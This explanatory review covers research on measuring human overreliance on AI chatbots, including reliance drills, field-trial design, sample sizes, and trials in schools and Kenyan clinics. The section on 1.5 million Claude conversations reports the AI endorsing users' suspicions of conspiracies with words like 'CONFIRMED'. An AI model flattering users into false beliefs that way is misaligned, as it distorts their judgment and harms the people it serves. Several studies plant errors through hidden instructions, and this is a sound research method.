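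When Teo and colleagues told the models to step in only if truly necessary, the results were similar. But when the models were shown the student's complete reasoning and whether the answer was right, they stepped in on less than 3% of the problems that the student had solved. So part of the difficulty seems to be predicting whether someone will succeed without help. Models also differ, with Gemini 3 Flash stepping in on only 13% of the mathematics problems that the student would have solved and GPT-OSS-120B stepping in on all of them.

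These differences suggest that constant help isn't inevitable, but Teo and colleagues did not train a model to give less help. They cite work by Ellis and colleagues (2025) on training assistants to empower their users, and describe how to balance immediate help with long-term success as an open problem. A developer might reward a model based on how well people later solve a problem without its help. That would be harder to measure than whether an answer is right, and if the developer used simulated students, those students might respond differently from real ones.

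Liu and colleagues also favour changing how developers build AI systems. They call measures such as limits on use or an AI that asks questions "band-aids", because people can still let the AI think for them whenever they like. Their experiments did not test this claim, as they included neither such measures nor a differently trained model. A model trained to reduce overreliance would have the same problem if users could switch to one that just gave them the answer.

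Holding back the answer is also wrong in many situations. A student practising fractions may benefit from a hint, but a parent who asks how much medicine a child can take needs the answer. The model often can't tell from the question whether the user wants to learn. The deployer of a school product knows more about its users' aims and can choose a mode that gives hints first.

### Training and interface changes together

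Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that changing the system around a model may foster appropriate reliance without changing the model itself. A proper test would vary both the system and the model, but published examples are hard to find. Shaw and Nave's third experiment comes closest, since it varied both the AI's accuracy and the conditions in which people used it. Giving people a bonus and feedback raised the share of puzzles they solved by similar amounts whether the AI was right or wrong. But hidden instructions, rather than training, determined the AI's answers, and few products could pay their users to be careful.

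The effects of training and interface changes can't simply be added together. In the invented example of 1,000 answers, training reduced the number of wrong answers to 50, and the new interface reduced the share of wrong answers that users accepted to 45%. If the interface worked as well with the better model, users would accept about 23 wrong answers. But they might find so few errors that they stopped paying attention to the extra steps and accepted 80% of the wrong answers. They would then accept 40, as many as less watchful users would accept without the new interface, and would still have to click through the extra steps.

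## How can overreliance be measured in a product that is already in use?

In an experiment, researchers know which of the AI's answers are wrong and can ask people for their own answers first. A company whose chatbot is already in use usually has neither advantage, so it must infer from records of what people typed, clicked and copied whether they accepted something false.

Two common laboratory measures are difficult to apply to a product in use because, like the two-stage test, they need a person's first answer. Switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer and adopt the AI's. Weight of advice is how far they move towards the AI's answer, so someone who guesses 100, sees 200 from the AI and settles on 150 has a weight of 0.5. Someone who asks a chatbot over twenty messages whether to change jobs may never have had a first answer. The chatbot's early replies also influence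 the person's later questions, and nobody can look up the right decision.

Ibrahim and colleagues match each of these difficulties with measures that might work better:

| Feature of chatbots | Why it makes measurement hard | Proposed measures | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with many turns | Reliance builds up without a single moment of decision | How much the user adopts over a session, and how much each turn influences them | Logs and transcripts |
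| Long answers that may be partly right | People can accept one sentence and reject the next | Amount of editing, similarity of sentences and paragraphs, parts accepted | The user's text before and after |
| Use for almost any task | Success means something different each time | Whether the user achieved their goal | Task results, later follow-up |
| Subjective questions | There is no right answer | Goals achieved, well-being, later behaviour | Surveys, tracking over time |
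| Fluent, persuasive text | Good writing is easy to mistake for accuracy | Acceptance compared with correctness, checking behaviour | Controlled studies with planted errors |

One proposal for tasks without a right answer is to judge reliance by its outcome. Overreliance would then mean relying on the AI and not achieving the desired result, though the result may take weeks to become clear. This definition counts bad luck as overreliance. A person who follows sensible advice about a job interview and isn't hired would count as overreliant, even though they may have had no better option.

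Counting reported incidents is a cruder way to measure outcomes. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and found that incidents involving overreliance increased as AI spread. Such counts include only mistakes that somebody noticed and reported, and one can't convert them into a rate without knowing how often people used the systems.

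### Why a high acceptance rate proves nothing by itself

Acceptance is often the easiest behaviour to record. A programming tool can log when a user inserts a suggestion, and a chatbot can log when a user copies an answer. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and users accept 900.

| | Right answers accepted, of 900 | Wrong answers accepted, of 100 | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
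| Users catch every error | 900 | 0 | 90% |
| Users can't tell right from wrong | 810 | 90 | 90% |
| Users reject only right answers | 800 | 100 | 90% |

The company's records would look the same in all three cases.

Changes in the acceptance rate are just as hard to interpret. Suppose a new model reduces the error rate from 20% to 5%, and users still accept 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, as they did before. They now accept 30 errors per 1,000 answers instead of 120, but overall acceptance rises from 84% to 88.5%, which might look like growing overreliance.

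To separate acceptance of wrong answers from acceptance of correct ones, a company can have experts judge a random sample of answers and then check which ones users accepted. This takes a lot of work when errors are rare. If 10% of answers are wrong, a sample of 200 contains about 20 errors. If users accepted 12 of those, the estimated acceptance rate for errors is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%. A sample this small is too imprecise to detect an interface change that lowers acceptance of errors by 15 percentage points. If only 2% of answers are wrong, the experts must judge about 1,000 answers to find 20 errors.

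The company could sample more heavily from answers in which the model has low confidence, and correct for this. But it would still find few of the model's confident errors. Experts can also disagree or make mistakes, and an audit of correctness is little help with questions about relationships or careers.

### What edits, clicks, questions and corrections reveal

An editing measure records how much of the AI's text a user changes. It can't distinguish someone who checks a good draft and leaves it alone from someone who never reads it. It also counts rewording a false sentence as less reliance, as in the PaperTrail experiment.

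Source clicks show that a user opened a page, but not whether they read it. They also leave out checks made on another device or with a colleague, and people who know the subject may have no reason to click. Even users who check may not catch the error, as the experiment with the fictional AI Theta showed. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest looking at clicks and reliance together, since heavy reliance with little checking may be a warning sign. For example, a company could look for users who copy many answers about medication and never open a source.

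Follow-up questions can express doubt, curiosity or confusion, and a user who leaves without asking one may have believed the answer or gone to check it elsewhere. A company could use software to pick out questions that challenge a claim, such as "Are you sure?", but it would still need to know what the user did after the reply.

Later corrections, such as a programmer undoing an accepted change or a user returning to complain, are better evidence that someone accepted an error, but they reveal only the errors that people notice. A product with no corrections may have a very accurate model or very trusting users. If a new interface helps people discover mistakes they had already accepted, the number of corrections may rise. The time between acceptance and correction would then be more informative than the number of corrections.

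### Do mouse movements and keystrokes give overreliance away?

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance in how people worked. They gave 77 participants from two universities a GPT-4-based chatbot that had hidden instructions to give false information and defend it when challenged. Participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised an article about sneezing, and planned a trip to Copenhagen.

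The researchers prepared 11 errors for the article and 20 for the trip. Each person's overreliance score was the share of these errors that remained in their final text. For the ranking task, the researchers based the score on how well people did with the chatbot compared to without it.

A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses longer than three seconds. Software divided these recordings into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds and grouped similar windows. The researchers then examined the groups whose members had unusually high or low overreliance scores and described five patterns. The paper's text and table give slightly different numbers of people for most patterns, so the last column shows ranges.

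| Behaviour | With high overreliance | With low overreliance | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting (trip) | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | One to three times a minute, sometimes with edits afterwards | 32–36 |
| Reading the task first (article, trip) | Pattern did not appear | Scrolling through the task at the start | 22 for the article, 11–13 for the trip |
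| Returning to the chatbot (ranking) | Looking at its answer again for each item | Reading its answer, then ranking several items alone | 24–25 |
| Moving around the text (article) | Scrolling quickly, then copying or pasting a long passage | Placing the cursor precisely and making small edits | 34–36 |
| Pausing before a question (ranking) | A long pause, then typing and deleting a message to the chatbot | Pattern did not appear | 9 |

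In the last and most surprising pattern, participants hesitated and asked a question, but they asked the same chatbot that had misled them. One wrote that they had discussed their disagreement with it and "it convinced me". A company that counted every follow-up question as a check would have wrongly classed these users as careful.

Little is known about how well the patterns predict overreliance. The software found 154 groups, and Liu and colleagues kept 54. To be kept, a group's average overreliance score in data set aside for testing had to be within 0.15 of its original average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two sets of scores could not differ significantly. Only 18 of the 54 had significantly higher or lower overreliance than the rest of the data. The researchers don't report how accurately the patterns identify an overreliant user, and they say they have too little data to build a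 predictive model. Each person also contributed many overlapping windows with the same score, so the statistical tests had much less independent information than the number of windows suggests.

Some of the connection between pasting and errors comes from the scoring itself, because anyone who pastes paragraphs full of errors without editing them will hand in those errors. The chatbot gave false information in every task, so the experiment can't show whether people would behave the same way with an accurate chatbot they had good reason to trust. The researchers also gave participants only 15 minutes per task and told them to use the chatbot, which may have encouraged quick copying.

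Liu and colleagues propose using the patterns to decide when to offer help. For instance, when someone repeatedly pastes long passages, the product could highlight names and numbers to check. The researchers did not test this, and false alarms could be a problem. Suppose users overrely in 50 of 1,000 sessions, and a detector flags 70% of those sessions and 20% of the others. It would interrupt 35 sessions in which users needed help and 190 in which they didn't.

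### How much of the work did the AI do?

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, measure how much work people hand over, whether or not the AI's output is correct. Their software uses keystrokes and screenshots to divide a person's work into steps. A language model, GPT-5.2, then picks out the steps done with AI and estimates which steps an average person would have taken instead. If the person took *n* steps and would have needed *m* without AI,

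offloading score = (*m* − *n*) ÷ *m*.

Suppose a programmer finishes a task in 10 steps and uses AI for two of them. If each of those two would have taken five steps by hand, the task would have taken 8 + 10 = 18 steps without AI. The score is (18 − 10) ÷ 18 = 0.44, so the AI saved 44% of the steps.

To test the score, the researchers had 40 freelance developers build small web applications with any AI tools they liked, giving half of them one hour and half four. Earlier research had found that people rely more on tools under time pressure, so a valid measure should be higher in the one-hour group. The offloading score averaged 0.451 with one hour and 0.308 with four (p = 0.018). The share of code that came from AI was also higher in the one-hour group (15% against 5%), but the difference was not significant (p = 0.072), and ratings of mental workload were almost the same in both groups.

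This is some evidence that the score measures reliance. It doesn't show that the score works better than the share of AI-written code, because one significant result and one that narrowly misses significance may not differ much. The calculation also counts every step equally, though deciding how to structure a program may take far more thought than copying a file. Human judges rated over 85% of a sample of the estimated steps as plausible, but nobody observed the same developers doing the work without AI.

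A high score is not necessarily a sign of overreliance. Padmakumar and colleagues asked 40 developers ten questions each about how their own programs worked. Developers with higher scores understood their programs slightly less well, but the correlation (r = −0.145) was too weak to distinguish from chance. It became much stronger (−0.440) when the researchers left out 11 people who understood their programs well despite having moderate or high scores. Leaving out people who don't fit a trend always strengthens it, so the second figure is weak evidence that the score predicts poor understanding.

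Five of the 11 said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build, and one described planning back and forth with the model to avoid getting stuck in "one line of thinking". The 11 seem to have handed over a lot of work and learned from it, so a company would need to measure understanding or errors as well as the offloading score. It would also need users' permission to record their screens and keystrokes, which would be easier to get from a few volunteers than from all its customers.

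### How much of a text comes from the AI?

An AI can influence a text even when the user doesn't copy any of its sentences. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, measured this influence with 47 people who wrote about a short story by O. Henry. Each person did an analytical task and a creative task. Participants with AI saw a complete answer for the analytical task and an outline for the creative task.

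The researchers compared every text with the AI's suggestion for that task, including texts by people who had never seen the suggestion. They needed those texts as a baseline because two people writing about the same story will use some of the same words and ideas anyway.

| Similarity to the AI's suggestion | Had not seen it | Had seen it | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in common | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.050 |
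| Grammatical structure | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.029 |
| Meaning | 0.642 | 0.676 | 0.086 |
| Positive or negative tone | 0.040 | 0.092 | 0.004 |

People who had never seen the AI's suggestion still scored 0.64 for similarity of meaning, so a product that measured only this might see a score of 0.68 and wrongly conclude that the AI had written most of the text. The differences between people who saw the suggestion and people who didn't were small on most measures, and only the difference in tone would remain significant after a standard correction for testing four measures at once. The suggestion had the most influence in the analytical task. That may be because people saw a complete answer instead of an outline, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

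Welzel and Vincent measured what they call "adoption", which they distinguish from overreliance. They had checked that the suggestions were accurate, so adopting them was not a mistake. A company could use the method to help detect overreliance if it also audited the claims that users adopted. On its own, the method may be more useful to schools that want to know whether students' work is their own.

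Similarity scores can also change users' behaviour when users see them. Welzel and Vincent showed four students live scores as the students wrote. One tried to lower the scores, while another noticed that they could rely on the AI more. Neither response necessarily makes the text more accurate.

### What 1.5 million conversations reveal

Most of these measures need a finished piece of work or a known right answer. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, instead looked for conversations in which an AI could undermine a person's judgment. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The study looked for three kinds of risk:

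- **Distorted beliefs:** the AI could lead someone to believe something false, for example by confirming a delusion.
- **Distorted value judgments:** the user leaves moral questions to the AI, such as whether they are a good person.
- **Distorted actions:** the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending a partner messages that the AI wrote.

The researchers analysed conversations with Clio, a tool that uses language models to find and summarise broad patterns. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that had little to do with these risks, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each risk in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe, and described the relevant behaviour. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group without quoting users, so the researchers could study common patterns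 without publishing anyone's conversation.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two risks were rarer at the severe level, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the same rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

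The rates vary widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those on health. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. A company that published only an overall rate could therefore report an improvement just because more programmers had started using its product.

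When the AI risked distorting users' beliefs, it most often did so by agreeing with them, and less often by making things up. In some conversations, Claude used words such as "CONFIRMED" to endorse users' suspicions that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were conspiring against them. Users often then built on the idea and asked for more confirmation.

### Why potential is not observed harm

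Sharma and colleagues compare a conversation's potential for harm with a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it, which creates a risk even though many patients receive good care. Similarly, if a chatbot tells a woman that her colleagues are plotting against her, the conversation has the potential to distort her beliefs whether she confronts her colleagues the next day or dismisses the idea.

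The study's ratings are about what a conversation could lead to, but Anthropic's own summary defines severe disempowerment potential as a state in which a person's "autonomous judgment is fundamentally compromised", which sounds like harm that has already happened.

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. Users had apparently adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and taken actions that conflicted with their values in 0.018%. Some people ended relationships because of beliefs the AI had endorsed. Others sent messages it had written and regretted them, saying things like "it wasn't me". Dividing 0.048 by 0.076 doesn't give the rate at which severe potential led to harm, because the researchers also looked for these signs in conversations with moderate potential.

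These figures probably leave out a lot of harm. The study examined each conversation separately, so it missed anything that happened after the user left, unless they returned to the same conversation and mentioned it. People who still believe something false have no reason to express regret, and most users who had adopted false beliefs expressed none.

Mistakes by the classifier could push the figures in either direction. The screening step missed slightly more than 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings. Opus 4.5's rating was within one level of a person's in more than 95% of test cases, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". False alarms also matter because the problem is so rare. If the classifier wrongly gave a severe rating to one harmless conversation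 in 2,000, false alarms would make up about 0.05% of all conversations, which is about two thirds of the reported rate for distorted beliefs.

The method is therefore better for comparing subjects, or versions of a product, than for estimating how many people come to harm. Sharma and colleagues have published their classification instructions, so other companies could run the same analysis, though comparing results between companies would need care because different products attract different users.

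### Why satisfaction is a poor measure

The same study shows that a company can't use user approval to measure appropriate reliance. In a separate sample of over 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than average.

Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't their own, perhaps because these signs often included regret. But ratings were above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Low ratings could therefore help detect some harm that users had noticed, but not false beliefs that they still held.

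Only some users leave ratings, and they may differ from the rest. The ratings also don't show how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. Even so, a company that tracked only approval ratings could mistake an increase in these conversations for an improvement.

In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine the cause. New Claude models came out around then, but the rise continued over several months, and the people leaving ratings may have changed. Usage records can show that something changed, but separating the possible causes usually takes a randomised comparison.

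### How a reliance drill works

A reliance drill avoids much of the uncertainty because the company knows where the errors are. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, compare it to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff. They propose five steps:

1. Decide what kind of error to plant. It should be serious enough to matter but not too obvious.
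2. Assess the risks, including whether someone can stop the drill before it does harm.
3. Run the drill and record whether the user notices the error.
4. Look for harm, both from the error itself and to staff morale.
5. Help people who missed the error, starting with a simple warning and moving to training if necessary.

Their main example is a clinic where AI drafts doctors' emails to patients. In about one email in a thousand, the AI inserts a small but important medical error. If the doctor tries to send the email with the error still in it, the system blocks it and flags the doctor as possibly overreliant. A hidden instruction can be enough to produce such errors. Hunter and colleagues used one to make GPT-4o mini answer a question about heart disease incorrectly and give a convincing explanation for its answer.

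This rate of planted errors is too low for judging an individual doctor. A doctor who handles 50 drafts a day would get about 12 planted errors a year. If the doctor caught nine of them, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 91%. Two hundred such doctors would produce about 2,400 results a year, enough to estimate their average detection rate fairly precisely. The drill is therefore better suited to testing a product or a department than to identifying careless individuals.

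The result also depends on which errors the company plants. Doctors may catch a tenfold overdose but fail to notice that a drug interaction was left out. Planting errors that resemble those found in audits would make the drill more realistic, and using the same mix each time would let the company compare results. People who know about the drills may check more carefully, which could protect patients, but the results would be less representative of a workplace without drills.

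Hunter and colleagues define overreliance as following AI advice on a problem that one would solve better alone, so missing a planted error isn't always overreliance. A medical student who doesn't know the right answer may need more training in medicine rather than a warning about AI. A drill can also make people too suspicious of correct drafts. Hunter and colleagues suggest a trial with medical students to test whether drills reduce overreliance, but report no results.

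### Ethical limits and debriefing

A drill deliberately gives someone false information, so it is acceptable only if the organisation can stop the error from having consequences. Hunter and colleagues advise particular caution where people work under time pressure, decisions are irreversible, or there are few safeguards. In a hospital, a manager could schedule drills away from emergencies and let doctors suspend them. For nuclear command, the researchers rule out live drills and would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

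Staff may also feel that their employer is trying to trick them, or they may switch to AI tools that the employer doesn't monitor. An organisation could reduce the deception by telling staff that drills will happen but not when. If managers use the results to punish people, staff will have a reason to hide mistakes, including those made outside drills.

Debriefing should start as soon as the drill ends. The organisation must first check that nobody has acted on the false information or passed it on. It should then show the user the error and the correct answer, and explain that it planted the error. Otherwise the user may blame the AI for a mistake it wouldn't normally make and start rejecting good advice. Hunter and colleagues also suggest using the debriefing to explain that people should neither dismiss AI advice nor trust it blindly. If many people missed the same error, the organisation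 should consider changing the product or the workload before retraining everyone.

Drills are much harder to justify with the public. A clinic can block an email, but a chatbot company can't stop someone who has closed the app from acting on a false answer about medication. An on-screen correction would have helped the man who replaced salt with bromide only if he had come back to read it. A company could instead test volunteers on invented cases, after telling them that some answers will contain errors. The volunteers would probably be more alert than ordinary users, so if they still missed many errors, the company would have good reason to worry about everyone else.

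## How can a field trial tell the effect of the interface from that of the model?

Suppose a company adds a panel of sources to its chatbot in March, and by May users accept 45% of wrong answers instead of 60%. The panel may have caused the drop, but other changes could also explain it. The developer may have updated the model, so that it makes different kinds of mistakes. Users may have learned where the chatbot tends to go wrong. They may also be asking different questions, as when students ask about exams in spring and travel in summer.

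A comparison group that keeps the old product during the same weeks solves part of the problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes such a comparison at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Penda gave half of its clinicians a tool called AI Consult, which used GPT-4o to check their notes and showed a red alert when it found a serious problem. Among these clinicians, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35% to 40% at first to 20% later. The software ran the same checks for the other clinicians but recorded the alerts without showing them. In that group the share stayed at 40%, so easier cases can't explain the drop.

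But Penda had made several changes for the same clinicians. It had made the tool faster, adjusted its alerts, coached clinicians and told them how they ranked against colleagues. The comparison shows that the combination of changes worked, but not which of them mattered. To separate the effects of two changes, researchers have to give some people one without the other.

### A trial with four groups

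A company can test a new model and a new interface by assigning users at random to the four combinations of old and new. It plants the same errors in every group to measure what share users accept, and experts audit a sample of ordinary answers to find out how often each model is wrong. The table gives invented results for 2,000 answers per group. As before, accepted errors are the number of wrong answers multiplied by the share accepted.

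| Group | Wrong answers | Share accepted | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old interface | 200 | 60% | 120 |
| Old model, new interface | 200 | 45% | 90 |
| New model, old interface | 100 | 70% | 70 |
| New model, new interface | 100 | 65% | 65 |

The new interface prevents 30 accepted errors with the old model but only 5 with the new one. The new model prevents 50 with the old interface and 25 with the new one, even though its users accept a larger share of its mistakes. A company that launched both changes at once would see accepted errors fall from 120 to 65, but wouldn't know that the new model alone would have cut them to 70.

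The interface lowers the share accepted by 15 percentage points with the old model and by 5 with the new one. This 10-point difference is called an interaction. If there were no interaction, the company could add the interface's effect to the model's to get their combined effect.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports an experiment with this structure, though both changes were to the interface and the AI stayed the same. Appropriate reliance was 61.8% with a single piece of advice, 63.1% with separate advice for each kind of data, 63.9% with explanations, and 66.9% with both additions. Explanations added 3.8 points with the separate advice and 2.1 points without it, so the interaction was 1.7 points.

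Using the same planted errors for both models makes the comparison fair but possibly unrealistic, because a better model's natural errors may be harder to notice than the planted ones. The company should therefore also check how often users accept the natural errors that the audit finds.

### Why the model version must stay fixed

If the developer updates the old model halfway through the trial, the old-model groups will have used two different models, and their average results won't accurately describe either one. The company therefore has to freeze the model version, along with the hidden instructions, the settings that control randomness and any search tool the model uses. It should also record the version with every answer.

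Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tried to do this in a later trial of AI Consult, described in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They name the GPT-4o release and its settings, and they kept the instructions under version control. But they give the release as May 2025, and the trial enrolled its first patients on 22 April. The date may be a mistake, or the model may have changed after the trial began. A model version number stored with each answer would show which.

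A behaviour can also move from the interface into the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Study Mode for ChatGPT* reports that Study Mode relied on hidden instructions at launch, and that OpenAI planned to build the behaviour into its models later. If OpenAI did so during a trial of Study Mode, students using the ordinary interface might start getting hints too, and the difference between the groups would shrink.

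Hidden instructions count as an interface change, but they still affect what the model writes. To test only the presentation, a company needs a change that doesn't alter the model's text. It could, for example, remove the typing indicator or the word-by-word display, which Ibrahim and colleagues say contribute to the illusion that the system is human.

"New model" can also be too broad a category. A new release usually differs from the old one in knowledge, style and speed, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of honesty training. To isolate it, the developer would need two versions of the same model that differ only in whether they had that training.

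The company should assign each user to one group for the whole trial, because someone who gets into the habit of checking sources with the panel may keep doing so without it. If colleagues share answers, everyone on a team should be in the same group.

### How many cases are enough?

To compare two shares, *p*₁ and *p*₂, a trial needs about this many independent cases per group:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

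The factor 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size (80% power) and a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none (5% significance). To detect a fall in acceptance from 60% to 45%, the company needs 7.85 × 0.4875 ÷ 0.0225, or about 170 planted errors per group. To detect a fall from 60% to 55%, it needs about 1,530 per group, because a difference a third as large takes nine times as many cases.

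A four-group trial measures the interface's average effect by comparing everyone who has the old interface with everyone who has the new one, whichever model they use. This comparison therefore needs about as many cases as a simple two-group trial.

If the company can't plant errors, it has to find natural ones. When 5% of answers are wrong, experts must audit about 3,400 answers per group to find 170 errors, and about 30,600 to find 1,530. Better models make fewer errors, so experts must audit more answers. At an error rate of 1%, finding the 170 errors needed to detect even the larger effect would require auditing about 17,000 answers per group.

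Interactions are harder to detect than average effects. Suppose each of the four groups has *n* cases, and the outcome has variance *v* in each. The interface's effect with one model is a difference between two groups, so its variance is 2*v*/*n*. Averaging the effects for the two models reduces the variance to *v*/*n*, but subtracting one from the other raises it to 4*v*/*n*. Detecting an interaction as large as the average effect therefore requires four times the total sample.

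In the invented trial, the interface's average effect and the interaction are both 10 points. The company would need about 730 planted errors in total to detect the average effect and about 2,900 to detect the interaction. Detecting an interaction half as large would take about 11,600. An interaction of 1.7 points, as in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, would take about 100,000 independent answers to detect reliably.

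### Repeated answers from the same user

Ten answers from one person contain less information than one answer from each of ten people, because some people accept almost everything and others check almost everything. In the experiment with the fictional AI Theta, for example, most people never opened a link, while some did so every time they could. To correct for this, researchers multiply the number of cases by the design effect:

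design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of cases per user, and *ρ* measures how similar one user's responses are to each other. *ρ* is 0 if a user's responses are no more alike than responses from different people, and 1 if each person always responds in the same way. The table shows what a trial would need to detect a fall from 60% to 45% if *ρ* were 0.2.

| Planted errors per user | Design effect | Planted errors per group | Users per group |
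|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 170 | 170 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 306 | 62 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 476 | 48 |
| 50 | 10.8 | 1,836 | 37 |

Planting 50 errors per user instead of 10 reduces the number of users needed in each group by only 11, and people who encounter 50 errors will probably become suspicious. Recruiting more users is usually better than testing the same ones more often.

Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies a *ρ* of about 0.006. That may be reasonable for whether patients recover, which depends on much besides the clinician, but it would probably be far too low for whether clinicians accept wrong advice. A company can estimate *ρ* in a small pilot, then analyse the full trial with a statistical model that gives each user their own baseline.

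### What to record besides accepted errors

The trial should also record how often users reject correct answers and how long tasks take. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, the median consultation took 11 minutes with or without AI Consult, so the checks added little delay.

Users who stop using the product can distort the results. Suppose 40 of 100 users are careless and accept 90% of the AI's errors, while the other 60 accept 40%, for an average of 60%. If the new interface annoys half of the careless users into leaving, the average among those who remain is 52.5%, although nobody has become more careful. The company should therefore report how many people left each trial group and, where possible, track the decisions of those who left. Users may also stay but ignore a feature. Clinicians had to press a button to use the first version of AI Consult, and they used it in only about 60%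 of visits, so Penda made the next version run automatically.

To detect dependence, the trial needs a test without AI. At Penda, the share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI Consult and hardly changed among the others. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes, which would be the opposite of dependence. The clinicians may also have learned to word their notes to avoid alerts, and a test without AI could rule that out.

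Results from the first week may reflect novelty. People may read a new warning carefully at first and ignore it a month later, or they may need a month to learn how to use it. At Penda, most clinicians resolved more alerts over time, but those with the most unresolved alerts got worse again towards the end. The company should decide in advance which later weeks count as the main result.

Participants drop out of long trials, and they may behave differently if they know that researchers are reading their conversations. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes controlled studies of chatbots that lasted from three to twelve weeks, and even twelve weeks may be too short to see a skill decline.

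### One model with two sets of instructions

The school trial that found worse exam results after practice with GPT-4 also tested a second version of the chatbot. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial, which involved nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, the students practised and then took an exam without help. Each class practised with an ordinary chatbot (GPT Base), a tutoring version (GPT Tutor) or only their books and notes.

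Both chatbots used GPT-4 and the same chat screen, and differed only in their hidden instructions. GPT Tutor's instructions included the correct solution, common mistakes and a direction to give hints without revealing the full answer. The table combines the average scores without AI and the adjusted differences from the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

| | Practice score, of 100 | Exam score, of 100 |
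|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Tutor avoided nearly all of the harm, but students who used it did no better in the exam than students without AI. Since the chatbots used the same model, their different results must have come from their instructions. This is good evidence that a deployer can reduce dependence without retraining a model.

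The trial can't fully separate the two parts of those instructions. GPT Base gave the right answer only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the solutions, so students who used it may have done worse because its errors misled them, because it did the work for them, or both. Bastani and colleagues favour the second explanation. When GPT Base often made reasoning errors on a practice problem, students who used it did worse on that problem but not detectably worse on the matching exam question. Students also mostly asked it for the answer. Experiments by Liu and colleagues, in which people copied correct solutions from GPT-5 and then did worse alone, support this explanation too.

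A four-group version of the trial would vary separately whether the model is given the solutions and whether it is told to offer only hints. If a chatbot that gave correct answers did as much harm as GPT Base, errors would not be the main cause of the harm.

The students' impressions would have misled the school. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had.

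OpenAI's trial of Study Mode had no group using ordinary ChatGPT, so it lacks the comparison that makes the Turkish trial informative. *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports that over 300 college students prepared for exams with either one of two versions of Study Mode or ordinary online resources and no AI. Those with Study Mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics, but not significantly higher in neuroscience. The gain in microeconomics may have come from having any AI at all, rather than from Study Mode's design.

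OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes a trial with four groups. More than 1,000 students at Bocconi University wrote marketing recommendations with ChatGPT, after training in causal reasoning, with both, or with neither. ChatGPT raised grades by almost one point out of five. The training didn't raise grades but led to more varied ideas, and students who had both got higher grades and more varied ideas. The trial separated the effect of AI from that of training the user, but it could not separate the effect of the model from that of the interface, because everyone with AI had the same ChatGPT.

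### Trials in clinics

The trials at Penda compared clinicians with and without AI Consult, so they measured the combined effect of the model and the interface. The study by Korom and colleagues covered 39,849 visits. Independent doctors read a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. In the first month, before the coaching, the reduction in treatment errors had been only 4%. This suggests that how an organisation introduces a tool matters, but the margins of error for the two periods overlap. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

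The later trial, with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients, measured patient outcomes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, clinicians with the tool saw 329 of the 353 patients. Assigning half of the clinicians at each clinic to each group, as Penda had done earlier, reduces this problem.

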